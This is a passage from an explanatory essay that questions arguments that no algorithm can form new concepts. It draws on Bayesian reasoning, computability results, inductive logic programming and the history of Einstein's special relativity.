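The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that someone begins with odds of 1 to 99 on a super-Turing mind, a probability of 1 percent. If leaps are equally likely on both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and Einstein's discovery leaves the odds at 1 to 99. If leaps are ten times as likely from super-Turing minds, the odds become 10 to 99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9 percent.

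| Likelihood ratio | Odds after the observation | Probability of a super-Turing mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 99 | 1 percent |
| 10 | 10 to 99 | about 9 percent |
| 99 | 1 to 1 | 50 percent |
| 891 | 9 to 1 | 90 percent |

A ratio as high as 10 is hard to get. We can see this by imagining 1,000 equally likely possibilities, with human minds super-Turing in 10 of them and computable in the other 990. For simplicity, we assume that super-Turing minds always make leaps eventually, and that computable minds do so whenever algorithms can. We also assume that, before looking at human history, we were 90 percent confident that algorithms can't make leaps. Leaps then happen in all 10 super-Turing cases and in only 99 of the 990 computable ones. Human minds are therefore super-Turing in 10 of the 109 cases with leaps, which gives the 9 percent in the table.

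On these assumptions, confidence *q* in the impossibility premise gives a ratio of 1/(1 − *q*). A ratio of 10 therefore requires 90 percent confidence, and a ratio of 99 requires about 99 percent. The ratio grows without limit as *q* approaches 1. Complete certainty gives the original argument, in which a computable mind could not have made the leap at all.

The 90 percent confidence has to come from something other than the leap itself. Someone who reaches it because Einstein's discovery seems mysterious, and then treats the discovery as further evidence for a super-Turing mind, has counted the same fact twice. In terms of probabilities, this double counting is the argument's circularity.

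A super-Turing mind may also not be much more likely to make leaps, because a super-Turing system need not be inventive. The accelerating machine could determine whether any given program halts, but nothing about this ability would lead it to question universal time. A defender could propose more specifically that minds have an uncomputable power to form new concepts. Leaps would be very likely on that hypothesis, but it is only one of many ways a mind might be super-Turing, so it should start with less than the full 1 percent. If it starts at 0.1 percent, a likelihood ratio of 10 raises it to only about 1 percent.

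Computable minds may also be fairly likely to make conceptual leaps. Schlereth himself, writing as ICBTheory, described how this could happen: if intelligence is just the rational ability to infer and to recognise patterns, then people were "muddling through or simply lucky" when they found relativity, and AI will soon stumble on innovations too. He preferred to think that people have abilities beyond rational inference. But many physicists were working on related problems around 1900, and if each had a small chance of hitting on the right idea, it would not be surprising if one did.

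Our inability to write down the rule Einstein followed is also weak evidence that the mind is not computable. We can't write down how we recognise faces either, and we should expect to be ignorant of our own methods whether or not the mind is computable, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Does every valid argument contain its conclusion?

A defender can object that the charge of circularity would apply to every valid argument, because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject at least one of its premises. For example, anyone who accepts the theorem about angles and has seen the draughtswoman divide them exactly must accept that she has another tool, but nobody thinks this makes the inference circular.

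The same point holds for probabilities. If we are certain of the human premise and 99 percent confident that the mind is computable, we can consistently give the impossibility premise a probability of at most 1 percent, because it is false if the mind is computable. But a similar limit applies to any valid argument, since the probability that all its premises are true cannot exceed the probability of its conclusion.

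This objection is correct that step 5 of the reconstruction does not by itself show that the argument begs the question. To show that, a critic has to ask what reasons support the premises.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on fallacies, Aristotle held that the premises of a demonstration must be "better known than" the conclusion. The theorem about angles meets this standard because we know the algebra much better than we know what is in the draughtswoman's toolbox. So even someone who was 99 percent sure that she had only a compass and a straightedge should change their mind after seeing her divide angles exactly.

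The impossibility premise does not meet the standard if Einstein's example is its only support. Someone who is 99 percent confident that the mind is computable will conclude that the premise is probably false, and nothing in the argument should change their mind. An independent proof could meet the standard, because it could be more certain than anyone's opinion about the mind.

Aristotle also treated the fault as a breach of the rules of debate. According to *Circular Arguments Analysis*, a 2006 conference paper, his view in the *Topics* was that a disputant commits the fault by asking her opponent to grant the very proposition she has to prove, and he did not regard this as an error of logic. Lander University's *Petitio Principii* draws a related distinction between circular arguments, which are failures of knowledge, and begging the question, which is a failure of dialogue.

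The second kind of failure depends on the audience. Schlereth's critics doubted the impossibility premise because they thought the mind might well be computable, so the argument by itself could not persuade them. It might still be useful to someone who believes, for reasons unrelated to Einstein, that no computer could have a new idea, but who also thinks the brain is a kind of computer. The argument shows that she cannot keep both beliefs if people have had new ideas, but she needs other evidence to decide which one to give up.

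## Can it be proved independently that no algorithm forms new concepts?

An independent proof that no algorithm can form new concepts would answer the charge of circularity. It would have to be a logical or mathematical proof because, as *Will AI Succeed?* points out, computability is a mathematical notion. Several authors have offered such a proof.

### Semantic closure

Schlereth's first proof starts from the finite set of symbols, Σ, in a system's frame. He argues that an algorithmic system can't invent a new basic concept, such as relative time, because it can't produce a symbol outside Σ. He calls this limit semantic closure.

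A Turing machine whose rule table mentions only 0 and 1 will never write a 2. Whether this limits its concepts depends on whether Σ, its set of symbols, is an alphabet, like the 26 letters of English, or a vocabulary, like the words in an English dictionary. People can coin new words, such as "oxygen", without adding letters to the alphabet.

Two symbols are enough. Computers commonly store each keyboard character as a row of eight 0s and 1s. In Einstein's theory, if one observer measures a position *x* and a time *t*, an observer moving at speed *v* measures the time

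t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where *c* is the speed of light. Someone can type this formula with 29 characters on an ordinary keyboard, so it fits into 232 binary digits. Any machine that can write 0 and 1 can write it.

Schlereth makes the same claim about a frame's rules. But a universal machine can follow any table on its tape, and a program can write a new table there itself. Schlereth's Newtonian machine could store its conversion rule as a line of text, "replace *x* with *x* − *vt* and keep *t*", and another part of the program could rewrite this line and then apply the new version. The machine's basic rules would not change, yet it might now convert measurements in a way that Newton's theory forbids. Most rewritten lines would be useless, and finding a good one might take a very long search, but semantic closure was supposed to show that no search could succeed.

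If Σ is an alphabet, a Turing machine obviously can't go beyond it, but a fixed alphabet doesn't prevent conceptual leaps. Einstein wrote out his theory in letters and mathematical signs that physicists were already using. If Σ is instead a vocabulary of concepts, the claim that a program can't go beyond it is no longer obvious. It restates the premise that no algorithm can form new concepts, so it needs its own proof.

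A defender can reply that a string of digits is not a concept until it means something. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) takes this view, arguing that an algorithm's model of the world is its world, so the algorithm cannot switch frames, and that the correlations it finds in data have no real meaning about anything outside that model. On this view, organisms, from bacteria to humans, differ because they define and pursue their own goals.

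This may be right about meaning, but the relevant sense of AGI is about ability. A machine that wrote down relativity unprompted, drew predictions from it and answered physicists' questions would have matched Einstein's ability, whether or not it meant anything by its words. If "forming a concept" also requires a kind of understanding that no computation can have, then the impossibility premise rests on a disputed theory of meaning, which the finiteness of Σ does not support.

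### Rice's theorem

Schlereth's main theorem is about the errors of a program π that answers every problem *x*. He compares each answer with the best possible one, Φ(*x*), and claims that for any margin ε, there is some problem on which π falls short of the best answer by at least ε.

The proof uses a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide for all programs which ones have it. Schlereth applies this to the property of being within ε of the best answer on every problem. Since no program can decide which programs have this property, he concludes that no program has it.

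That does not follow. Consider the property of giving the answer 0 for every input. No program can recognise all the programs that have it, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Take any program P and any input for it. Write a new program, Z, which receives a number *n* and runs P on that input for *n* steps. If P has halted by then, Z answers 1. Otherwise it answers 0.
2. If P never halts, Z always answers 0. If P halts after 500 steps, Z answers 1 for 500 and for every larger number.
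3. A program that could always tell whether Z is a constant-zero program could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

But it is very easy to write a constant-zero program. "Ignore the input and print 0" is one.

A worse problem is that Rice's theorem applies only to properties that at least one program has. If Schlereth can use the theorem, then some program comes within ε of the best answer on every problem, which contradicts his conclusion. If no program does, the theorem doesn't apply, because a program that always answers "no" correctly decides whether any given program has the property.

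The conclusion is still true for some choices of Φ. If Φ is the halting function, every program that always answers gets infinitely many cases wrong. If it got only finitely many wrong, a programmer could add a list of corrections and solve the halting problem, which is impossible. But if Φ is addition, an ordinary program makes no mistakes. Schlereth's theorem doesn't supply a task whose best answers people can compute but no Turing machine can, which he would need to establish a barrier between people and machines.

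He also assumes that no program could list all the problems in question, but this doesn't show that no program could solve them all. For example, no program can list exactly those programs that never halt, yet a program that measures the length of any text will give the correct length of every one of them. If the problems are infinitely long, neither a program nor a person can read one to the end.

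Even a correct version of the theorem would rule out only an optimal AGI, not a human-level one. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who hold that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They say that general intelligence has no clear boundary and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". Even someone who doubts their verdict on present systems can agree that a threshold is wrong if every human fails it.

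Schlereth also argues from statistics. He says that in fields such as radical innovation, a few outcomes are so extreme that the probability of an outcome *x* falls off only as *x*^(−α), with α no greater than 1. The average is then infinite, and he concludes that inference fails in principle and learning can't converge.

The distribution, as literally described, does not exist, because its probabilities would add up to infinity instead of 1. In a similar distribution that does exist, the probability of an outcome greater than *x* is 1/*x*, for every *x* from 1 upwards. The average is infinite, as Schlereth wants, but half of all outcomes are below 2. A program can discover this by sorting 10,001 observations and taking the middle one, which will usually be within a few hundredths of 2. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is exactly 2 in natural units here, although Schlereth says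 it is also undefined in such cases. A learner that insisted on estimating the average would fail, whether it was a machine or a person.

### New capabilities from old parts

Mappouras and Rossides define AGI differently, as the ability to innovate in some field in a way that unlocks "new and previously unknown functional capabilities". They claim to have formally proved that no algorithm can demonstrate a functional capability that was not already present in the initial algorithm, and they conclude that no algorithm can be truly creative in science, engineering, art or sport. They accept that AI models can combine and permute their existing capabilities.

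Logic gates provide a simple test. A NAND gate is an electronic part that takes two binary digits and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers can build any digital logic circuit out of NAND gates alone, so one might try to prove the claim by induction on the number of gates. A single NAND gate has no new capability. Suppose that a circuit of *n* gates has none either. Another gate adds only the capability of a NAND gate, which the circuit already had. It would follow that no circuit, however large, has a new capability.

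The function XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. No single NAND gate can compute it, however one connects the inputs, but four gates can. The first takes the inputs *a* and *b*. The second takes *a* and the first gate's output, the third takes *b* and the first gate's output, and the fourth takes the outputs of the second and third.

| *a* | *b* | First gate | Second gate | Third gate | Fourth gate |
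|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is XOR. The induction rests on the false assumption that a circuit can do only what its gates can do separately. The same reasoning would show that no brick bridge can span a river, because no single brick can and each step adds only one more brick.

Mappouras and Rossides can answer that XOR is a combination of existing capabilities, which they have already allowed. But if a combination can count as a new capability, algorithms produce new capabilities all the time and the proof fails. If combinations never count, the theorem may be true, but nothing shows that people do any better. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, combines mass, distance, multiplication and division. A defender would need to identify a human idea that is more than a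 combination of earlier ideas and observations, and give a reason for thinking so other than its brilliance, since combinations can also be brilliant.

Combining existing functions can also produce impressive results. *Beyond Turing Machines* (Ammon, 2009) describes a program called SHUNYATA that analysed the proofs of simple theorems and composed elementary functions into new programs for proving theorems. One of these programs found a simpler proof than any before it of SAM's Lemma, which was roughly at the limit of what automated provers could do at the time.

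The phrase "already present in the initial algorithm" could also mean that the algorithm, given its inputs, was bound to show the capability eventually. In that sense, a deterministic program never gains a capability it did not already have latently. But a newborn Einstein might have had relativity latently in the same sense, given the books, teachers and experiences he would encounter. Whether he did is again the question of whether the mind is computable.

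The definition seems to come from an earlier paper by one of the two. In *Turing Test 2.0*, Mappouras (2025) divides a system's information into two kinds. Functional information enables the system to do something, while non-functional information is information the system has but can't yet use. Mappouras defines general intelligence as the ability to turn non-functional information into functional information, with no outside help except being told whether an attempt passed or failed. The system must then be able to solve the new task consistently.

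His main example is Turing's wartime work on the German Enigma cipher. Turing knew how the machine worked and had many encrypted messages. He noticed that certain phrases, such as names and weather reports, kept recurring, and that searching for them would make decoding much faster. These phrases had been in the messages all along, but they became functional only when Turing saw how to use them.

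A very short program can do something of the same form. Say its task is to decode messages in which every letter has been replaced by the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. The program is given this rule and a list of common English words, but not the number. It tries all 25 possibilities on a pile of messages, keeps the one that produces the most English words, and uses it to decode every later message in that cipher. The number was in the messages all along, but nobody supplied it, and the program can now decode the cipher, which it could not do before.

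Mappouras writes that a system which passes any test of this kind has reached AGI, so his rules, taken literally, imply that this program has. He could object that the program already had the ability to find the number built in. But Turing also knew beforehand how to look for patterns, and that people who write weather reports repeat themselves.

The paper's experiments don't support the impossibility premise either. Mappouras asked four chatbots from early 2025 to draw a clock showing half past six. All could describe where the hands should go, but most of their pictures showed the hands near ten and two, as in clock advertisements. They also tended to draw an octagon when he asked for a hexagonal stop sign, although ChatGPT sometimes got this right after hints and corrections. Mappouras says that failing such a test does not prove a lack of general intelligence, and he calls passing one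 an open challenge for AI. Seven months later, he and Rossides announced a proof that no algorithm could have the capability in question.

Mappouras also proposes a harder test in which each AI model learns only from the previous model's output, and he cites research in which such chains of models get worse until they produce only noise. He argues that people have added to their knowledge from one generation to the next. But people could observe the world while they did so. He mentions that adding real data reduces the decline in AI models, but rules this out as outside help. A fair comparison would also deny people new observations, such as Newton's observation of a falling apple.

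In an interview on ID the Future's *Irreducible Intelligence* (2026), Mappouras said that intelligence need not mean "inventing something new per se", because the invention might already exist somewhere. His test is whether the system reaches a capability that nobody gave it. This standard is reasonable but much lower than requiring capabilities previously unknown in a field, and there is a good case that programs that learn from data meet it.

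### Can a program introduce a new term?

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel made a more careful case in his 1966 book *Philosophy of Natural Science*. Scientific theories usually contain terms that don't occur in descriptions of the evidence for them. A table of gas pressures, for example, doesn't mention molecules. A mechanical rule that led from evidence to theories would have to introduce such terms, and Hempel thought that no general rule could be expected to do this. He presented this as a reasonable expectation and did not prove it.

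Since then, computer scientists have built programs that introduce terms. They work in inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn logical rules from facts and examples, and they call the introduction of new terms predicate invention. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) gives the classic example. A program receives facts about who is whose mother and who is whose father, along with examples of grandparents, and has to find out what a grandparent is. Using only the terms it was given, it needs four rules:

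1. A is a grandparent of B if A is the mother of someone who is the mother of B.
2. A is a grandparent of B if A is the mother of someone who is the father of B.
3. A is a grandparent of B if A is the father of someone who is the mother of B.
4. A is a grandparent of B if A is the father of someone who is the father of B.

With a new term, *inv*, three rules are enough:

1. A is a grandparent of B if A is *inv* of someone who is *inv* of B.
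2. A is *inv* of B if A is the mother of B.
3. A is *inv* of B if A is the father of B.

The new term means "parent", although that word appears nowhere in the facts or the examples. *Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019) reports that MIL, a learning method, invented this relation while learning about grandparents.

Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, describe the program POPPI, which also invents terms. It extends an earlier program, POPPER. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) explains POPPER's method. POPPER proposes a set of rules and tests it on the examples. If the rules miss a correct case or let in a wrong one, POPPER works out which other sets of rules must fail for the same reason, excludes them, and tries again. Every step of this procedure is algorithmic, and the procedure resembles Karl Popper's account of science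 as conjecture and refutation.

If Hempel's claim is that no mechanical procedure ever introduces a term missing from its data, these programs refute it. A defender can still say that "parent" is only shorthand for "mother or father". *ANDRE* (2026) supports this point, because its rule-learning system solved the grandparent task with the four longer rules, without inventing a new term. The two sets of rules also imply the same facts about who is a grandparent.

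The shorthand becomes more useful as the task grows. Without the new term, a program that defines an ancestor ten generations back needs 1,024 rules, one for each sequence of mothers and fathers. With the term, it still needs only three. Important scientific concepts can be shorthand too. Acceleration is the rate of change of velocity, and velocity is the rate of change of position, so physicists could in principle do without both words. Yet Cropper and Morel, following a standard AI textbook, list Galileo's invention of acceleration among the inventions behind the greatest paradigm shifts in science. If definable concepts don't count as leaps, some of the best examples supporting the human premise don't count either.

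A program can also introduce a quantity that isn't shorthand for anything in a single observation. For example, a program might receive only the changes in velocity, in metres per second, when pairs of objects collide. When A and B collide, A's velocity changes by 6 and B's by −3. When B and C collide, B's changes by 6 and C's by −2. The program has a general instruction to try assigning each object a fixed number if this makes all the records fit one simple rule. It assigns 1 to A, 2 to B and 6 to C, so that in each collision the first object's number times its change in velocity cancels the second object's. Physicists call this number mass. The program can then predict that if A and C collide, A's velocity will change by six times as much as C's, in the opposite direction, although it has no record of such a collision.

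Here the programmer decided in advance what sort of concept the program might try, which is a serious limitation of many such systems. It also affects the more ambitious ones. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof-of-concept system that uses concepts to discover physical laws without prior physical knowledge. Systems like this are better evidence than the family tree, because the argument is about concepts like those of physics. But people who build a machine to rediscover known physics already know which kinds of concept work there, and they may unintentionally build some of this knowledge into its methods. Rediscovery shows that a mechanical process can form a scientific concept, but not how far the same process would get where nobody knows the answer.

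Inventing useful terms is also still difficult. In 2019, several popular rule-learning systems could not invent terms at all. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* adds that invented terms lack meaningful names, which makes it hard for people to see what they are for or to reuse them. According to *Inductive logic programming at 30*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell regards the automatic invention of high-level concepts as the most important step still needed for human-level AI, so he evidently thinks that step is possible.

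### Fodor's parallel argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor started from a premise much like Schlereth's and drew a conclusion about people. His argument, which he first set out at length in *The Language of Thought* (1975), goes roughly like this:

1. To learn a concept, a person has to form a hypothesis about what it applies to and test that hypothesis.
2. She can form the hypothesis only if she already has the concepts that occur in it.
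3. This is no obstacle if the new concept is built out of others. A child who has "mother", "father" and "or" can form the hypothesis that a parent is a mother or a father.
4. A primitive concept is not built out of others. If "red" is primitive, the only correct hypothesis is that it applies to red things, and nobody can form that without already having the concept "red".
5. So nobody ever learns a primitive concept.

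Fodor inferred that our primitive concepts must be innate. He also thought that very few of our concepts are built out of others, and for a time he was willing to count even "carburettor" as innate.

The second step applies semantic closure to people. If it shows that machines can't acquire new primitive concepts, it shows the same about Einstein, who must either have built relative time out of concepts he already had or have been born with it. Either way, he didn't acquire a new primitive concept, which is what Schlereth says machines can't do. *What is Intelligence?*, an introductory talk from the University of Salzburg, also treats people and machines alike. It says that no rule, procedure or amount of computing derives the step to a new formal language, and that this is a challenge for a first-year student, a Nobel laureate and any AI "equally".

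Most philosophers find Fodor's conclusion hard to believe, and many reject his first step. People may acquire some concepts through changes in the brain that don't involve testing hypotheses. Fodor later accepted that people could acquire concepts without learning them in his strict sense. But this reply applies equally to machines. A neural network trained on photographs doesn't put forward hypotheses in a language either, yet it gradually comes to distinguish things it couldn't before.

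The psychologist Susan Carey gives a different reply, based on how children learn to count. Children first recite "one, two, three, four" as a meaningless rhyme. They learn what the first few words mean by matching them to small groups of objects, and then notice that each next word goes with one more object. They can then use the rest of the list to think about numbers they had no concept of before. Fodor's defenders object that children must already have some idea of "one more" to notice the pattern. If Carey is right, people can get new concepts by learning symbols first and their meanings later. Nothing in the account so far suggests that a program couldn't do the same.

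One can also accept Fodor's argument in a harmless sense. A newly installed programming language can already express every Turing-computable function, but someone still has to write the programs. Likewise, minds that start out able to express every concept they will ever have may still need centuries of collective work to find the useful ones. On this view, the creative part of science is finding useful concepts, and the fact that they were always expressible does not make finding them less creative.

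### Stepping outside a list

Post's theorem comes closest to proving that something always lies beyond a given machine, although a mechanical procedure can find the statement that the machine misses. Logicians have since generalised this with the idea of a productive set. A set is productive if some program can take any program that lists only members of the set and produce a member that is not on the list.

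One productive set consists of the programs that compute a value for every whole number from 1 upwards and never get stuck. The shortest proof is in Ammon (2010), in *Informal Concepts in Machines*. Let a program list functions *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, each of which gives a value for every whole number. Define a new function *g* by

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

For any *n*, one can calculate *g*(*n*) by finding the *n*th function on the list, applying it to *n* and adding 1. So *g* is Turing-computable. But *g* differs from the first function in its value for 1, from the second in its value for 2, and so on. Therefore it is not on the list.

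Ammon's example is a list in which the first function always gives 1, the second always gives 2, and so on. The new function, *g*₁, is then *n* + 1. Adding *g*₁ to the top of the list and repeating the step gives another new function, *g*₂.

| Function | Value for 1 | Value for 2 | Value for 3 | Value for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *f*₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *f*₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
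| *f*₄ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *g*₁ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| *g*₂ | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Given the text of the program that makes the list, another program can use the recipe above to write a program for *g*. So an algorithm can reach something outside this list. Anyone who argues that no algorithm could reach relativity because it lies outside Newton's frame has to rule out a mechanical step of this kind. This step is not itself a conceptual leap, though, since it uses the same method every time.

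One program can repeat the step any number of times. Another can merge the original list with *g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃ and all the later functions into a single list. That list is missing a function too, which the same step finds, so a second endless round can begin, then a third. Logicians number these rounds with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond infinity. Each round that someone can describe by a program is mechanical. But no single program can carry out every possible round, because everything it produced would form one computable list, which would again be missing a function. To keep going for ever, someone would have to keep finding new ways to describe the rounds and recognise which descriptions are sound, and no program can recognise this in every case.

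The other difficulty is checking the list. If the seventh program never produces an answer for the number 7, neither does *g*. No program can tell in general whether another program always produces an answer. A person who could always tell, or who could recognise every sound description of a further round, would be super-Turing. Gödel thought that a mind that keeps developing might go beyond mechanical procedures, but the theorem about lists doesn't show that anyone can do either.

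Ammon builds a theory of machine creativity on this theorem. In 2009 he called a system creative if it can determine values of functions that no Turing machine computes. Such a system must not be cut off from its environment, because it changes its own description by interacting with it. Ammon said then that this did not refute the Church–Turing thesis, and he explained why in 2010. A creative machine can find an unlimited number of values of an uncomputable function, but it can't find the value for every input. An ordinary program can also find an unlimited number of values of the halting function, for example, because infinitely many programs obviously halt.

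*Artificial but Not Intelligent* (2023), an essay on the limits of AI, cites Ammon and loosely sketches a proof from the same part of computability theory. Theorems like these show that each individual program has limits. To conclude from them that people can do more than any program, one must also assume that no single program could describe what a person does, which is again the point in dispute.

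Ammon later made a stronger claim. *An Effective Procedure for Computing "Uncomputable" Functions* (Ammon, 2013) describes a procedure whose steps are all Turing-computable, and argues that the procedure computes a function, ω, that no Turing machine computes. The procedure keeps a table of values. From time to time, someone may give it a program that lists functions, and it then constructs a function missing from that list and enters the new function's code number in the first free place in the table. If someone asks for a value that is not in the table yet, the procedure enters a fixed default value for it.

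Ammon's own examples show that the value of ω(1) depends on what people give the procedure, and in what order. In one, someone asks for ω(1) first, and the answer is the default. In the other, the procedure receives a program first, and ω(1) is the code number of a newly constructed function. A Turing machine that computes a function has to get the value from the input alone, while Ammon's procedure also receives help along the way. He concedes that if a Turing program supplies this help, another program can list all the values of ω, though he replies that this restriction makes the procedure less general. That is true, but it means that anything uncomputable in the results has to come from whoever supplies the help. In the same sense, a program that copies what someone types would "compute" the halting function if the typist already knew all its values.

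## What did Einstein do, and could a search procedure have reached it?

A proof about the machine in Schlereth's example would not apply to Einstein, because the machine knows only Newton's physics and Einstein knew much more. He had Maxwell's equations for electricity, magnetism and light, and he had read the physicist Hendrik Lorentz. He also knew of experiments that were hard to reconcile with Newton's way of converting one observer's measurements into another's. Weinstein (2025) lists several, including Fizeau's result for light in moving water and the repeated failure to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light.

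### The road to special relativity

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled at a fixed speed, *c*, relative to the ether, so an observer at rest in the ether would differ from all others. Mechanics has no such special observer, so a passenger in a smoothly moving train can't tell from the way a ball falls whether the train is moving. The principle of relativity extends this to all of physics, so that the laws are the same for every observer in uniform motion.

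*On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (Einstein, 1905) begins with a magnet and a wire. In the theory of the time, a magnet moving through the ether creates an electric field, which drives a current in a wire at rest. If the wire moves and the magnet rests, there is no electric field, and the current has a different explanation. Yet the current depends only on how the magnet and the wire move relative to each other. Einstein took this as a sign that absolute rest plays no part in electricity, just as it plays none in mechanics.

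In *How Einstein Did Not Discover*, the historian and philosopher of physics John Norton (2016) reconstructs the work that led to that paper. According to Norton, Einstein worked on the problem for seven years or more, and nearly all of that work was on electrodynamics. By the end of 1901 he no longer believed in a state of rest in the ether. He then tried to change Maxwell's theory so that light would leave at speed *c* relative to its source. In such an emission theory, light from a moving car's headlights travels faster than *c* relative to the road. This would have satisfied the principle of relativity without any new idea about time, but Einstein could never make all the other electrical effects fit. He considered changing the accepted ideas of space and time only in the final weeks, as a last resort.

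Einstein faced three plausible claims that could not all be true: the principle of relativity, the claim that the speed of light does not depend on the motion of its source, and Newton's rule for converting measurements between observers, under which all observers share one time. If light passes one observer at *c*, Newton's rule implies that it passes a second observer, moving in the same direction at 0.6*c*, at only 0.4*c*. But the other two claims imply that both observers measure *c*.

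| Claim given up | Resulting theory |
|---|---|
| Principle of relativity | Ether theory |
| Light's speed is independent of its source | Emission theory, which Einstein tried and Walter Ritz later developed |
| All observers share one time | Special relativity |

Lorentz had already supplied the formula for the third option. In 1895 he introduced an auxiliary quantity, *t* − *vx*/*c*², which simplified the equations for a system moving at speed *v*. He called it "local time" but did not think it was the real time for anyone. In 1907, in a passage that Norton reads as autobiographical, Einstein wrote that one needed only to realise that this quantity could "simply be defined as 'time'".

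The French mathematician Henri Poincaré came even closer. He submitted a memoir in July 1905, before he could have learned much from Einstein's paper, dated 30 June. According to *Lorentz, Poincare, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2025), the memoir contains the complete conversion formulas, the rule for adding velocities and an application to gravitation. But Poincaré kept the ether and still distinguished true time from local time.

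Popular accounts mention little of this. They usually say that Einstein imagined chasing a beam of light as a boy and later asked what it means for two clocks to agree. Norton doubts that either thought experiment accounts for much of the discovery. Einstein first wrote about the light beam in 1946, long after the psychologist Max Wertheimer had questioned him at length about his discovery. The clock procedure is in the 1905 paper. In a simplified version, two clocks agree if a flash leaves clock A when A shows 0, reaches clock B when B shows 1, and returns to A when A shows 2. Norton points out that this procedure yields nothing unusual in an ether theory or an emission theory. To conclude that observers in relative motion disagree about which clocks agree, one must already have accepted both the principle of relativity and the constant speed of light.

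The table above is probably tidier than Einstein's own thinking. *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (2019) notes that no document directly shows his thinking before 1905, so historians rely on his papers, letters and later recollections. Norton also allows for rare moments of insight. Still, what we know looks more like a long process of elimination than a sudden departure from Newton.

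### Deriving relative time from old assumptions

In *Some general remarks on the principle of relativity* (1910), the physicist Vladimir Ignatowsky asked whether the formulas of special relativity were the only ones that satisfied the principle of relativity. He made no assumption about light and found that the principle almost determines the formulas. The version here follows Pal's *Nothing but Relativity*, which uses simpler algebra.

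One observer measures the position *x* and the time *t* of an event. A second observer, moving at speed *v* along the same line, measures *x*′ and *t*′. Both clocks show 0 when the observers pass each other.

1. No place or moment is special, so a rod must have the same length wherever it lies. This makes the conversion linear: *x*′ = A*x* + B*t* and *t*′ = C*x* + D*t*. The four coefficients depend only on *v*.
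2. The second observer is always at *x* = *vt*, and always at *x*′ = 0. So B = −*v*A.
3. For the second observer, the first is moving at −*v*. By the principle of relativity, the same formulas with −*v* in place of *v* must convert the measurements back. Space is also the same to the left as to the right. Together these conditions give D = A and A² − BC = 1.
4. It follows that C = −(A² − 1)/(*v*A), so only A is still unknown.
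5. Now add a third observer, who moves at speed *u* relative to the second. Converting from the first observer to the second and then to the third must give a conversion of the same form. This works only if (A² − 1)/(*v*²A²) has the same value for every speed. Call this constant κ.

Solving for A gives 1/√(1 − κ*v*²), which physicists write as γ. The conversion is then

x′ = γ(x − vt)

t′ = γ(t − κvx)

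If κ = 0, then γ = 1 and *t*′ = *t*, which is Newton's universal time. If κ = 1/*c*², the formulas are Einstein's. Pal shows that a negative κ leads to contradictions. For any positive κ, all observers agree on one speed, 1/√κ.

At *v* = 0.6*c*, for example, Einstein's value of κ gives γ = 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25. After 10 seconds, a clock moving at this speed has travelled 6 light-seconds, a light-second being the distance light covers in one second. It then shows

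t′ = 1.25 × (10 − 0.6 × 6) = 8

So 10 seconds pass while the moving clock shows 8. With κ = 0 it would show 10.

The same formula makes simultaneity relative. Suppose two lamps, one at *x* = 0 and the other 10 light-seconds further on, both flash at *t* = 0. For the moving observer, the first lamp flashes at 0, but the second flashes at 1.25 × (0 − 0.6 × 10) = −7.5, or 7.5 seconds earlier.

The derivation doesn't give the value of κ, which has to come from experiment. Ignatowsky pointed out that any phenomenon could be used to find it, such as the contraction of a moving metre rule. That contraction was too small to detect directly in 1910, so he used the electric field of a moving charge. Pelissetto and Testa (2015), in *Getting the Lorentz transformations without requiring an invariant speed*, also conclude that electromagnetism matters here only as a way to fix the invariant speed. *Convergences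 and Divergences* (2025) says of a similar derivation that it no longer needs the constancy of the speed of light as an axiom, but that the principle of relativity alone does not imply this constancy.

This derivation counts heavily against Schlereth's example. His machine uses the rule "replace *x* with *x* − *vt* and keep *t*". Suppose it is also given the assumption that no place, direction or uniformly moving observer is special, which is already true in Newton's mechanics. The machine could delete the words "keep *t*", work out what the other assumptions allow, and estimate κ from measurements. Universal time is one value of κ, and every other permitted value makes time relative. These steps are all algorithmic, and the machine could do the same for each of its other assumptions and keep whichever result fitted the data best. Nothing in Newton's symbols prevents a machine from reaching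 Einstein's formula by generating possibilities and testing them.

Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. Ignatowsky started from Einstein's theory, five years after Einstein published it. Galileo didn't derive special relativity, though Pal cites a 1994 paper by A. Sen titled *How Galileo could have derived the special theory of relativity*.

The assumptions are also harder to state than they look. Ignatowsky thought it obvious that if I see you moving at *v*, you see me moving at −*v*. Tan (2026), in *From Symmetry and Continuity to the Lorentz Transformation*, cites a proof that this does not follow from the principle of relativity alone, and derives it by adding an assumption about how conversions combine. According to *A Discussion of Special Relativity* (2012), the philosopher Roberto Torretti found inconsistencies in Ignatowsky's assumptions. Ignatowsky also declared that his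 constant could not be zero, and so overlooked Newton's case, which a program that tried every value would have included.

### Is reaching the formula the same as understanding it?

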